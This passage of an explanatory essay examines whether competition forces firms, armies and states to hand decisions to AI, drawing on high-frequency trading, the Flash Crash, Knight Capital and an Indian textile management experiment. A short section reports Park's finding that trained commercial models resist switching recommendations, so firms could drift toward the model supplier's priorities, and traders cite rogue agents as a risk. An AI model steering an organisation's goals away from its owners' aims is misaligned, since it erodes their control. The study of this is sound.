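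In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general form of the idea, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". It holds that economic and military competition confines societies to certain combinations of technology and social organisation. Dafoe added that this depends on the scale being studied. A historian of one factory could be right that its owners and workers shaped the machines to suit themselves, even if a historian of a continent over three centuries is also right that the same machines appear everywhere.

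The condition protects the competition argument from some easy objections. One law firm that prospers without AI is little evidence of what rivalry will do to an economy in fifty years. But the condition also weakens the merger claim, which is about each organisation and not just the average one. If the process holds only at large scale, many companies, and perhaps whole countries, could avoid merging with AI for longer than anyone now alive will live.

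### Firms and armies that don't adapt

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the economist Sidney Winter examined what selection would need to produce the firms Friedman described. Lewontin's three conditions must hold, and the third, faster growth, can fail if the owners of profitable firms prefer to take the profits out. Circumstances must also stay fairly steady. For example, a bank that dismisses its loan officers during a boom will look efficient until its borrowers start to default.

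Winter and Richard Nelson later built an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow decision rules and occasionally search for better ones, rather than calculating the best course of action. More profitable firms tend to drive out less profitable ones, but the industry may never settle into a final state. Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines with genes. The comparison is loose because an animal can't change its genes, while a firm can change its routines on purpose and can therefore abandon delegation as well as copy it.

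Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms accept satisfactory results instead of seeking the best possible ones. A firm sets a target, such as last year's profit plus a little, and looks hard for alternatives only when it misses that target. A bank that is meeting its targets might keep its reviewers for years after a cheaper arrangement became available, because nobody had looked for one.

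Defenders of selection can reply, with good reason, that what counts as good enough rises as competitors improve. If rival banks become more profitable, shareholders will expect the same, and last year's respectable result will count as a failure. Settling for good enough would then delay adaptation without preventing it, and the length of the delay would depend on how much money the firm can afford to waste. AI may also shorten the delay. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) points out that firms settle for good enough because managers have little time to find and compare options, and AI is attractive partly because it does this work for them.

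The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in the 1970s and 1980s that selection itself makes organisations rigid. Customers, creditors and regulators prefer organisations that perform the same way every time and can account for what they did. This requires fixed procedures, which are hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected an organisation to face a higher risk of failure while it changed its core, which they defined as its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. They considered goals the hardest of these to change.

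A bank that moves from level 2 delegation to level 4 changes its forms of authority, and at level 5 it changes who sets its goals. According to the merger claim, competition will force such changes. But if Hannan and Freeman are right, competition also harms organisations that make them, at least while the changes are under way.

But if existing organisations are too rigid to change, newcomers can replace them. A new bank that uses AI to make its decisions from the start has no loan officers to retrain and no managers protecting their departments. Such banks could take over the industry even if every established bank refused to delegate decisions to AI. This argument is convincing for software and online retail, where new companies can enter easily. It hardly applies to states, because new states seldom appear and rarely replace old ones by performing better. It also applies poorly to political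 parties where electoral rules favour the two largest.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) concluded that organisations in the same field often come to look similar for reasons other than efficiency. Governments and powerful customers demand certain practices, professionals carry the habits of their training from one employer to the next, and managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem respectable. A hospital might buy an AI system because its insurer wanted one or its director was embarrassed not to have one, even if it did not help patients.

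Alchian had already described such copying and thought it mostly sensible, because imitating those who have succeeded is a reasonable rule when nobody can calculate the best course. He thought customary mark-ups and accounting ratios came from copying what had worked before. He also noticed that people who copy badly sometimes invent something better by accident.

Both accounts can explain the same adoption curve, but they differ on what happens to an organisation that abstains. If the practice works, the organisation ends up with higher costs or worse decisions. If the practice only looks good, the organisation loses reputation, which can still harm it when investors or voters share the fashion. A chief executive who fears a falling share price is under pressure to announce an AI strategy. But that pressure lasts only as long as investors believe in AI, and an announcement may relieve it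 without changing who makes decisions.

Armies can also misjudge a new technology by fitting it into the way they already fight. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but as the world's best user of battleships, it first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

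Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. Money is less of an obstacle when the technology has a large commercial market. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots. The leading military often struggles most, because it is hard to argue for upheaval in an organisation that believes it is already ahead.

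He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. An army can therefore adopt a lot of AI without disrupting the work of anyone important. Software that sorts drone video, as in the US military's Project Maven, mostly saves analysts' time, whereas software that planned a campaign would take over the work of the officers who had to approve its purchase. Resistance should be greatest at the deeper levels of delegation, the ones that matter for the merger claim.

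Someone who believes in selection can answer that the British navy suffered for its mistake, and Horowitz himself uses the story to warn the United States against complacency. But while the navy lost its lead, Britain remained a state with a navy, allied with the power that had overtaken it. Many governments might accept such a decline if the alternative was to surrender control of their armed forces.

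### Rivalry between states and the spread of machines

Testing Waltz's claim requires a measure of competition that doesn't depend on who copied whom. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*, provide one in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

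Their data cover twenty technologies, among them railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. The outcome is the yearly growth in the amount of a technology per person, such as kilometres of railway per head. They stop counting a technology once the country that uses it most begins to use less of it, so that a country that sends fewer telegrams after the telephone arrives doesn't appear backward.

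They infer competition from how evenly power is spread among states. For each year they take every state's average share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then calculate

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where πᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states. The score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. In a world of four states where one holds 70% and the others hold 10% each, it is 0.6. The real scores range from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat a low score as a sign of fierce competition, and they find that years with low scores had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending.

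Their formal model explains why equality should create pressure. A government gets into a dispute with probability p, and its opponent's strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ. Defeat is a loss of 1. An extra unit of strength lets the government beat another 1/(2γ) of its possible opponents, which reduces its expected loss by p/(2γ). With p at 20% and γ at 2, that reduction is 0.05. If γ is 1, so that opponents are closer in strength, it doubles to 0.1. When states differ widely in strength, a slightly stronger army changes the outcome of few disputes.

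The rest of the model covers domestic politics, where firms that a new technology would hurt offer the government support to block it, while consumers offer support to let it in. Everyone, including these firms, suffers if the country loses a dispute. So as an extra unit of strength becomes more valuable, the firms gain less from blocking the technology, and the government favours adoption more.

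The data fit this prediction. Use of a technology grew by 4.26% a year at average concentration, and by 5.6% when concentration was one standard deviation lower. Over ten years, those rates raise the amount per person by about half and by nearly three quarters, respectively. This difference is larger than those the study associates with comparable changes in civil war, war between states or a country's level of democracy. It widens by about 20% if the researchers leave out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies least likely to help a country resist an enemy.

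One worry is that the measure of power includes steel and energy, which are closely related to the technologies whose adoption it is supposed to explain. Milner and Solstad recalculated it without steel and energy and found a slightly stronger relationship. They also found that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this test shows which changes came first, but not whether they caused the later ones.

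The evidence is weaker than its size suggests. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so it effectively compares 188 years in which much else was changing. When the researchers average the data by year and account for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect falls by more than a third. It remains substantial and persists after adjustments for the Cold War and the aftermath of the world wars, but other slow changes might explain more of it. Milner and Solstad also suggest another possible explanation. When power is spread among many states, the leading ones find it harder to agree to withhold their technology. Technology would then spread faster because it was easier to buy, whether or not states felt threatened.

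Their case study of Sweden gives better evidence of the effect of fear. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals to fund railways, and private attempts had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and when parliament met a few weeks later, supporters now argued that railways would help defend the country. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. People had long known that trains could move troops, but the war made this seem more urgent. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

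Sweden also shows the limits of the concentration measure. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by the study's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war among Sweden's powerful neighbours probably mattered much more to its parliament than the overall distribution of steel and soldiers.

The study's main limitation for AI is that it counts machines that didn't take over decisions from people. People still decided where railways should run. Sweden gave wide powers over the main lines to Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's engineering corps, so in this case rivalry moved authority from one group of people to another. The study also leaves out management practices, which are a closer parallel to delegation. Its results make it plausible that rivalry leads governments to override domestic resistance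 to new technology, which supports part of the pressure claim. They don't establish whether governments that refused a technology suffered for it.

### Six tests of forced delegation

A bank's purchase of loan software doesn't by itself show whether rivals forced the bank to buy, or whether it was following a fashion or responding to a lower price. Six further observations help to distinguish these reasons and to show how far the bank has gone towards merging with AI.

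| Test | Counts for forced delegation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: does delegation follow rivals' gains? | Organisations delegate after rivals that delegated have pulled ahead | They delegate before any rival has gained, because the software is cheap or fashionable |
| Intensity: is it greater where competition is fiercer? | Exposed organisations delegate sooner and further than sheltered ones | Monopolies and protected bodies delegate just as much |
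| Cost of refusal: do refusers shrink or die? | Organisations that leave decisions to people lose profit, territory or votes | They hold their position for years |
| Depth: does authority rise through the levels? | Machines that used to advise begin to act without approval, and later to set goals | Machines go on advising, or take over only more routine tasks |
| Reversal: are those who take decisions back punished? | Organisations that restore human control fall behind their rivals | They restore it and do no worse |
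| Goals: do the organisation's aims change? | AI comes to decide what the organisation pursues, and people cannot restore the old aims | Owners, voters or commanders still set the aims |

Timing, intensity and the penalty for refusing mainly test the pressure claim, depth and goals test the merger claim, and reversal bears on both.

Timing can mislead because people act on what they expect. Sweden began its railways before anybody had attacked it, and a firm may delegate because it foresees losses. Early adoption is therefore evidence against forced delegation only if there is no sign that the organisation feared a particular rival. Minutes and speeches from the time are better evidence of such fear than what managers say afterwards, when they may use competition as a respectable excuse for an unpopular decision.

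The intensity test needs a measure of competition chosen before anyone sees the results, or it will have the same weakness as Waltz's explanation of Britain. Milner and Solstad cite a review which found that companies adopt technology faster in industries less dominated by a few large firms. The number of firms is a rough measure, though, because two airlines on one route may compete harder than twenty solicitors in one town. Fierce competition can also discourage delegation if customers leave after the first serious mistake.

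Surviving companies are poor evidence of whether refusing AI harms a company. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, until the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A few thriving companies that refused AI, or adopted it, may likewise have been lucky, and we can't judge that without knowing how many others did the same and failed. Well-run firms may also adopt new technology sooner, in which case they would have outgrown the others anyway. An experiment with management practices in Indian textile mills is useful here because it used random assignment, which removes this difficulty.

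Depth is hard to judge from an organisation chart. Park draws on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. When an AI system chooses which options a manager sees and supplies the reasons for each, the manager may decide very little despite signing everything. It would be more revealing to know how often people change the system's proposals and whether they ever choose an option it left out.

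Few organisations take decisions back from AI, either because they are trapped or because they are satisfied. Even an expensive reversal doesn't necessarily show competitive pressure. A bank that dismissed its loan officers would have to recruit and train new ones to reverse the decision, even if it had no rivals. Only the business it lost to competitors would count as evidence for the pressure claim, but either cost matters to the merger claim, because people who can't afford to take control back don't have it in practice.

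An organisation's goals might also change without anyone deciding to change them, and Park provides some experimental evidence of how. A company that buys access to a commercial AI model can adjust the instructions it gives, but it can't alter the training the seller used to steer the model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta twenty business dilemmas, each with two options, and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. He tested Meta's Llama before and after this training, and the trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate task, training changed which of a company's stakeholders the model put first.

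The scenarios were invented, and a recommendation becomes company policy only if managers follow it. If managers did follow the model's recommendations, a company could drift towards its supplier's priorities even if no rival forced it to. The drift would count towards a merger only if the company could no longer overrule the model, change supplier or stop using such models.

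## Trading firms and automated orders

Share trading is the example that best supports the claim. Trading firms compete directly, measure their profits every day, and long ago stopped requiring a person to approve each order. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial transactions between buyers and sellers. Trading in shares, currencies and government bonds is now almost entirely electronic.

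Exchanges first automated the matching of buyers with sellers. In London, dealers moved from the trading floor to screens and telephones after the reforms of 1986, and in 1997 the exchange began matching orders for the largest companies' shares by computer. Trading firms then automated the orders, so that a program decided what to buy, when and at what price, within limits that people had set. This is level 4 delegation because people look at the results only afterwards.

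Regulation as well as rivalry led to automated trading. American rules that took effect in 2007 forbid an exchange to execute a trade at a worse price than another exchange is offering. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains that this works only if exchanges and traders can find and reach each other's prices efficiently. By 2021 sixteen American exchanges were trading the same shares, too many for anyone to compare prices by telephone.

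### Why the fastest order wins

Suppose a company's shares trade on exchanges A and B. On B, a market maker (a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and profits from the gap between its two prices) is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00. Then a large purchase on A pushes the price there to £10.02. The offer on B is now stale, because anyone who takes it pays £10.00 for something worth £10.02. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms' programs send orders to take it. Exchange B processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order for all the shares arrives before the cancellation, the rival gains £20 at the market maker's expense.

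Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. It takes no judgement about the company, only speed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often such races happen. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers used records that Britain's financial regulator had required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. These contained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between the exchange and its users about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015. They included failed orders for offers that were already gone and failed requests to cancel offers that someone had already taken. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at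 least one succeeded and one failed.

Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as that margin. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

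Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money, judging by the price one second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake is about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The cost of the races comes to about £53 per £1 million traded outside them, and the researchers calculate that removing this cost would cut what investors pay to trade at short notice by 17%.

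In the competition argument, human review uses up part of the advantage of automation. In these races it would use up all of it.

### Why no firm can leave the race alone

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of exchanges. When an exchange handles messages one at a time, one firm's message has to come first, even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment. If one of five equally fast firms is a market maker whose offer the news has made stale, the other four will try to take the offer before it can cancel, and the market maker will lose four times out of five. Market makers recover these losses from investors by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

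A firm can't escape by refusing to spend money on speed. Suppose two firms compete for £10 million a year in stale offers, and a faster connection costs £3 million. If neither buys one, they win equally often and make £5 million each. If only one buys, it wins all of it and makes £7 million after costs, while the other makes nothing. If both buy, they split the money evenly again but make only £2 million each after costs. Buying is better whatever the other firm does, so both buy, and together they spend £6 million to divide the same £10 million. The strategic delegation model had the same problem, except that the program didn't have to be better than the owner.

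To trade faster, firms have bought microwave links between cities, space for their servers next to the exchange's servers, and chips with the trading rules built in. In about a decade, the time advantages they compete for shrank from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges trade in batches instead, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in each interval and execute them together at a single price. Arriving a millionth of a second earlier would hardly ever matter, market makers would usually have time to withdraw stale offers, and firms would have to compete on price. This would end the arms race for speed, but firms would still have to delegate orders to software because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve one.

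Taiwan's stock exchange ran an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with shares in South Korea, which had responded similarly to the pandemic. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to traders who accepted their outdated offers. Trading costs rose for the most traded shares and stayed about the same for the least traded ones, and total volume increased.

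Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) describes the same event as a success, citing more than twice as many shares on offer and narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. As a market maker, Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in the answer. The academic study is more convincing on costs because of the comparison with Korea. Still, the auctions in question ran every five seconds, so they are an imperfect test of auctions run every tenth of a second.

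Exchanges also have a reason to keep the race going, because they sell speed. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from fast data and server space, while the average trading fee was a hundredth of a cent per share. In their model, a single exchange that switched to trading in batches would win customers. But if the others copied it, none could charge for speed, so all prefer to leave things as they are. A legal requirement would solve the problem, and they think a smaller push might too, such as a period of exclusivity for the first exchange to switch. The head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2014 that she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to exchanges trying batches themselves. The fifth premise of the competition argument, that nobody can stop the process,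 therefore holds for trading firms but not for their regulators.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official account by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the fall to a mutual fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (worth about $4.1 billion) tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

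High-speed firms bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them, many to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Then an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes.

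Trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits. To decide whether to resume, staff had to work out whether the data were wrong and how much risk the firm was carrying, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few genuine offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

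Competition doesn't explain the fund's part in this, because the fund could have sold the way it had within the previous year. It made that sale, which was of similar size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Competition better explains why the firms on the other side had so little to fall back on when their programs stopped.

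Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012, mostly through its own mistakes. An SEC (2013) investigation found that Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing program and had broken that function in 2005 by moving some code. In July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August customers' orders triggered the old function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing just 212 customer orders.

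Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Knight also lacked an adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, which would have caught the difference between 212 and 4 million. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with Getco, another automated trading firm.

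The theory that firms skip checks when other people bear the losses doesn't fit Knight well, because Knight's own loss was 38 times the $12 million penalty it paid to the SEC. The firm had a strong reason to check, but it seems not to have asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Halts, checks and shut-off controls

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges worked out a rule that pauses trading in a single share if its price moves too far. Later that year, the SEC also adopted a market access rule, which, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed set limits on credit or capital. That rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC brought its first case under it against Knight. Since 2018, European rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm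 to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

These limits don't appear to have slowed delegation. The London races took place five years after the Flash Crash, and Budish, Lee and Shim found that Nasdaq's revenue from connections and server space grew by 16% a year between 2006 and 2017. We can't know how fast it would have grown without the rules, but they probably had little effect, because software carries out most of the checks. The Chicago pause, for example, started automatically and lasted five seconds. The market access rule also applies to every American broker with direct access to an exchange, so it gives none of them an incentive to drop the checks before its rivals do.

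The rules changed the work of staff, who no longer review orders but instead choose the thresholds at which a program must stop, test new code before it goes live, and decide whether to restart after a halt. Knight's staff failed at the testing, and reacting faster to individual orders would not have helped them much.

### What people still decide

People at trading firms also decide which markets to enter, how much money to risk and which strategies to use. In an older system, a researcher might notice that two share prices usually move together and write a rule to trade on the difference. With machine learning, the researcher chooses the data and a measure of success, and software finds the pattern, so the software chooses part of the strategy as well as executing it. According to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, such strategies now dominate,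 and firms that once competed on specialised fast chips compete on computing power instead.

Firms have also begun to use AI agents for higher-level work. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, reports from an October conference that the hedge fund Bridgewater has AI that suggests research questions unprompted. Choosing what to investigate used to be a researcher's job, so Bridgewater has delegated, at level 2, a decision that matters more than any single trade. Robinson also reports that Two Sigma, another investment firm, has a system that tracks who owns each AI agent and which tools it can use.

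In most accounts from 2026, people are still in charge. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes agents that help human managers by analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviews the deputy investment chief of the asset manager Acadian about combining automated execution with human oversight. Traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

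Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast. Firms also have a reason to keep quiet if their AI finds a profitable strategy by itself. Their hiring is a little more informative. Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push* reported in September 2026 that the hedge fund Citadel was recruiting investment researchers from AI laboratories. A firm that could already leave strategy to software would need them less, though some of the recruits may be there to build that software.

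### The six tests

The timing of delegation supports the claim only for the later part of this history. Automation made trading cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, so firms had reason to adopt it even if no rival had pulled ahead. The firms that later paid for more speed were almost certainly reacting to rivals or anticipating them, because saving five millionths of a second is worthless unless someone else might otherwise trade first.

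The intensity of competition supports the same conclusion. A market maker with offers on several exchanges is exposed to every race and can't approve orders one by one. A pension fund that plans to hold its shares for ten years might lose £53 on a £1 million purchase, and can leave the choice of shares to a committee. Six firms win most of the races, but they compete fiercely, so the number of competitors would be a misleading measure of intensity here.

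Aquilina and colleagues cite Swedish data in which faster trading firms earned significantly higher profits than slower ones. In their extension of the 2015 model, slow market makers can survive, but they lose every race over their own offers and make no profit. Both results compare fast programs with slower ones, so they do not measure the harm to a firm of refusing programs altogether. Human intermediaries lost most of their business to electronic trading, which suggests that this harm was severe. But some of those firms presumably closed and others bought computers, and only the closures are evidence of the harm from refusing.

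The case begins to favour the sceptics on depth, because authority over orders rose to level 4 and has stayed there for years despite intense competition. Machine learning has let the software make a wider range of decisions within that level, while the research agents of 2026 mostly inform and recommend.

The best support for the claim is that no single firm can return trading decisions to people without leaving the business. Firms that went back to manual trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 couldn't keep up. That afternoon was extraordinary, but even on a normal day, faster firms would trade against a manual market maker's outdated prices. A regulator could, however, slow down all the firms together. Taiwan's stock exchange was one of the world's twenty largest while it matched orders once every five seconds, which is long enough for a person to stop a bad order.

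Owners of trading firms still set the goals, decide how much to risk, and can close a strategy that loses money. Profit is also an unusually easy goal to supervise, because firms can count it every evening. If a program began to pursue something else, a trading firm would probably notice within days, whereas a government or political party might take years.

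## Indian textile mills and today's business users of AI

Competition might not make a weaving mill adopt a better method, because the mill may never find out that another mill wastes less yarn. A trading firm, by contrast, finds out almost at once that a rival was faster. Researchers can test whether competition spreads better methods by giving one to randomly chosen firms and seeing what happens to the others. Economists began such an experiment near Mumbai in 2008, using management methods that had been standard in richer countries for decades.

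### An experiment with 17 firms

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested the effect of management on large textile firms. Many economists had assumed that competition drives badly managed firms out of business, and therefore that a practice that looks bad must suit local conditions. On this view, a mill might have no quality control because wages are so low that mending flawed cloth costs less than preventing the flaws.

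Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) describe the design in a working paper of the same title. They offered free consulting to 66 firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and 17 accepted. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need help or that it would take too much of senior managers' time. All 17 firms that accepted were owned and run by families. They had about 270 employees each and had been in business for 20 years on average.

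These firms had 28 plants, and the researchers could measure 20 of them in detail. They picked six control plants at random, then 14 treatment plants from the 11 firms without a control plant. Consultants spent a month studying each of the 20 plants and recommending changes. In the treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping managers make them. The remaining eight plants received no consulting but belonged to the same firms, so the researchers could see whether owners copied what worked.

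The consultants recommended 38 practices, including recording each defect by type, discussing the records every day, servicing looms before they broke down, sorting and labeling the yarn, keeping the factory floor clear, and rewarding good work. At the start, 93% of the treatment plants already recorded defects, but only 29% looked at the records daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on them. Firms held about four months' supply of yarn, including some they didn't know they had.

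The treatment plants went from using 26% of the practices to using 63%. The control plants, which got only the month of diagnosis and advice, increased their use by 12 percentage points. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* that defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

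The researchers estimate that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. They inferred this from changes in quality, stock and output because the owners would not show their accounts. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices, so on these figures it would have paid for itself within a year.

### Why the owners had not changed already

Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant still lacked each practice. At the start, about 15% of the practices were missing because owners had never heard of them, and slightly over 45% because owners had heard of them but thought they would be unprofitable. Many owners said their quality already matched that of other local firms. They may have been right, but those firms were also bad by international standards. This fits Armen Alchian's comparison of competition to a race, which the fastest runner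 wins even if everyone loafs.

The firms could afford the changes themselves, which cost less than $3,000 per firm. Over the two years of the study, they invested an average of $880,000 each in other things. Lack of time was a bigger obstacle, because owners already worked 68 hours a week. Owners also took time to trust the consultants, who often had to try a change on a few looms before they were allowed to make it in the whole factory.

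The badly run firms survived because better-run firms couldn't easily expand and displace them. Owners let only relatives make important decisions about money and purchasing, because they feared that a hired manager would buy overpriced yarn from friends and take a share of the proceeds. Indian courts were too slow to protect them much against this. A firm's size therefore depended more on how many brothers and sons the leading director had (a correlation of 0.69 with employment) than on how well he managed it (0.22). The best-managed firm had only one plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another.

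New firms faced the same shortage of trusted relatives, and a 50% tariff kept out cheap Chinese cloth. So the fourth premise of the competition argument, that firms which don't adopt the better method shrink or disappear, was false in this industry, even though the better method was very valuable.

### What remained nine years later

In 2017 Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to all 17 firms and persuaded them to take part again (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). Only one was closing, a firm that had received the full treatment. Its owner had died without close male relatives to take over, and the land was worth more as housing.

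| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Both groups had slipped back, and the gap between them had narrowed from 20 percentage points to 14. But in a regression that adjusts for the plants' 2008 scores, the researchers estimate the treatment's effect at about 20 points in 2017, almost the same as in 2011. Based on how many looms each worker could tend, they estimate that workers in the treated firms were about 35% more productive than those in the control firms.

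The plants kept the practices that had brought quick savings. None of those that had started recording defects by type, clearing out old stock or servicing looms before they broke down had stopped. They were more likely to drop wall displays and some tasks that needed a manager's daily attention, such as meetings about defects. More than half of the practices dropped in the treatment plants were dropped after a new plant manager arrived.

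The methods spread within firms but hardly at all between them. By 2017 the treated firms' untreated plants used as many of the practices as their treated plants. Control firms had copied a few practices from elsewhere in the industry, but none reported learning anything from the treated firms. Imitation, which is supposed to be the fast way competition changes an industry, was very slow here.

Selection was also slow. Treated firms opened more plants than control firms in the first three years, which suggests that good management helped them grow. By 2017, however, they had about 16% more looms than control firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 17 firms. Over nine years, that is less than 2% a year, too little for selection alone to transform an industry within two centuries.

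### From management methods to AI

The experiment gives reason to doubt that firms must adopt whatever works. But it concerned practices that people carried out in a sheltered industry, and there are reasons to think AI could spread faster.

Mill owners in Mumbai had never heard of some of the practices, but every chief executive today has heard of AI, and many companies are trying to sell it to them. A firm can try an AI subscription for a month at a tiny fraction of what the consulting would have cost. Software can check the defect records without reminders from a busy director, and a firm can't lose it to another employer, although the supplier may withdraw or change it.

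AI might even remove the obstacle that protected the badly run firms. Software has no friends to favour and leaves a record of every purchase, so an owner might safely let it buy yarn. If so, the best-managed firm in the study could open a second factory without needing a brother, and take customers from worse-run rivals. Selection would then begin to work as the competition argument assumes. Nobody has shown that this would happen in Indian textiles, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a forecast.

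The 38 practices had worked in factories around the world for decades, so the mill owners who doubted them were wrong. A firm today has better grounds for doubting that AI will improve its results.

### How many businesses use AI, and for what

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function. The share rose to about 18%, but the new wording probably explains most of the increase.

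Large firms have adopted AI fastest since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages the six survey rounds up to early October 2026. The share using AI was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30% in February, and 23.3% among firms with fewer than five. Later figures may not be fully comparable, because an executive order has since made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

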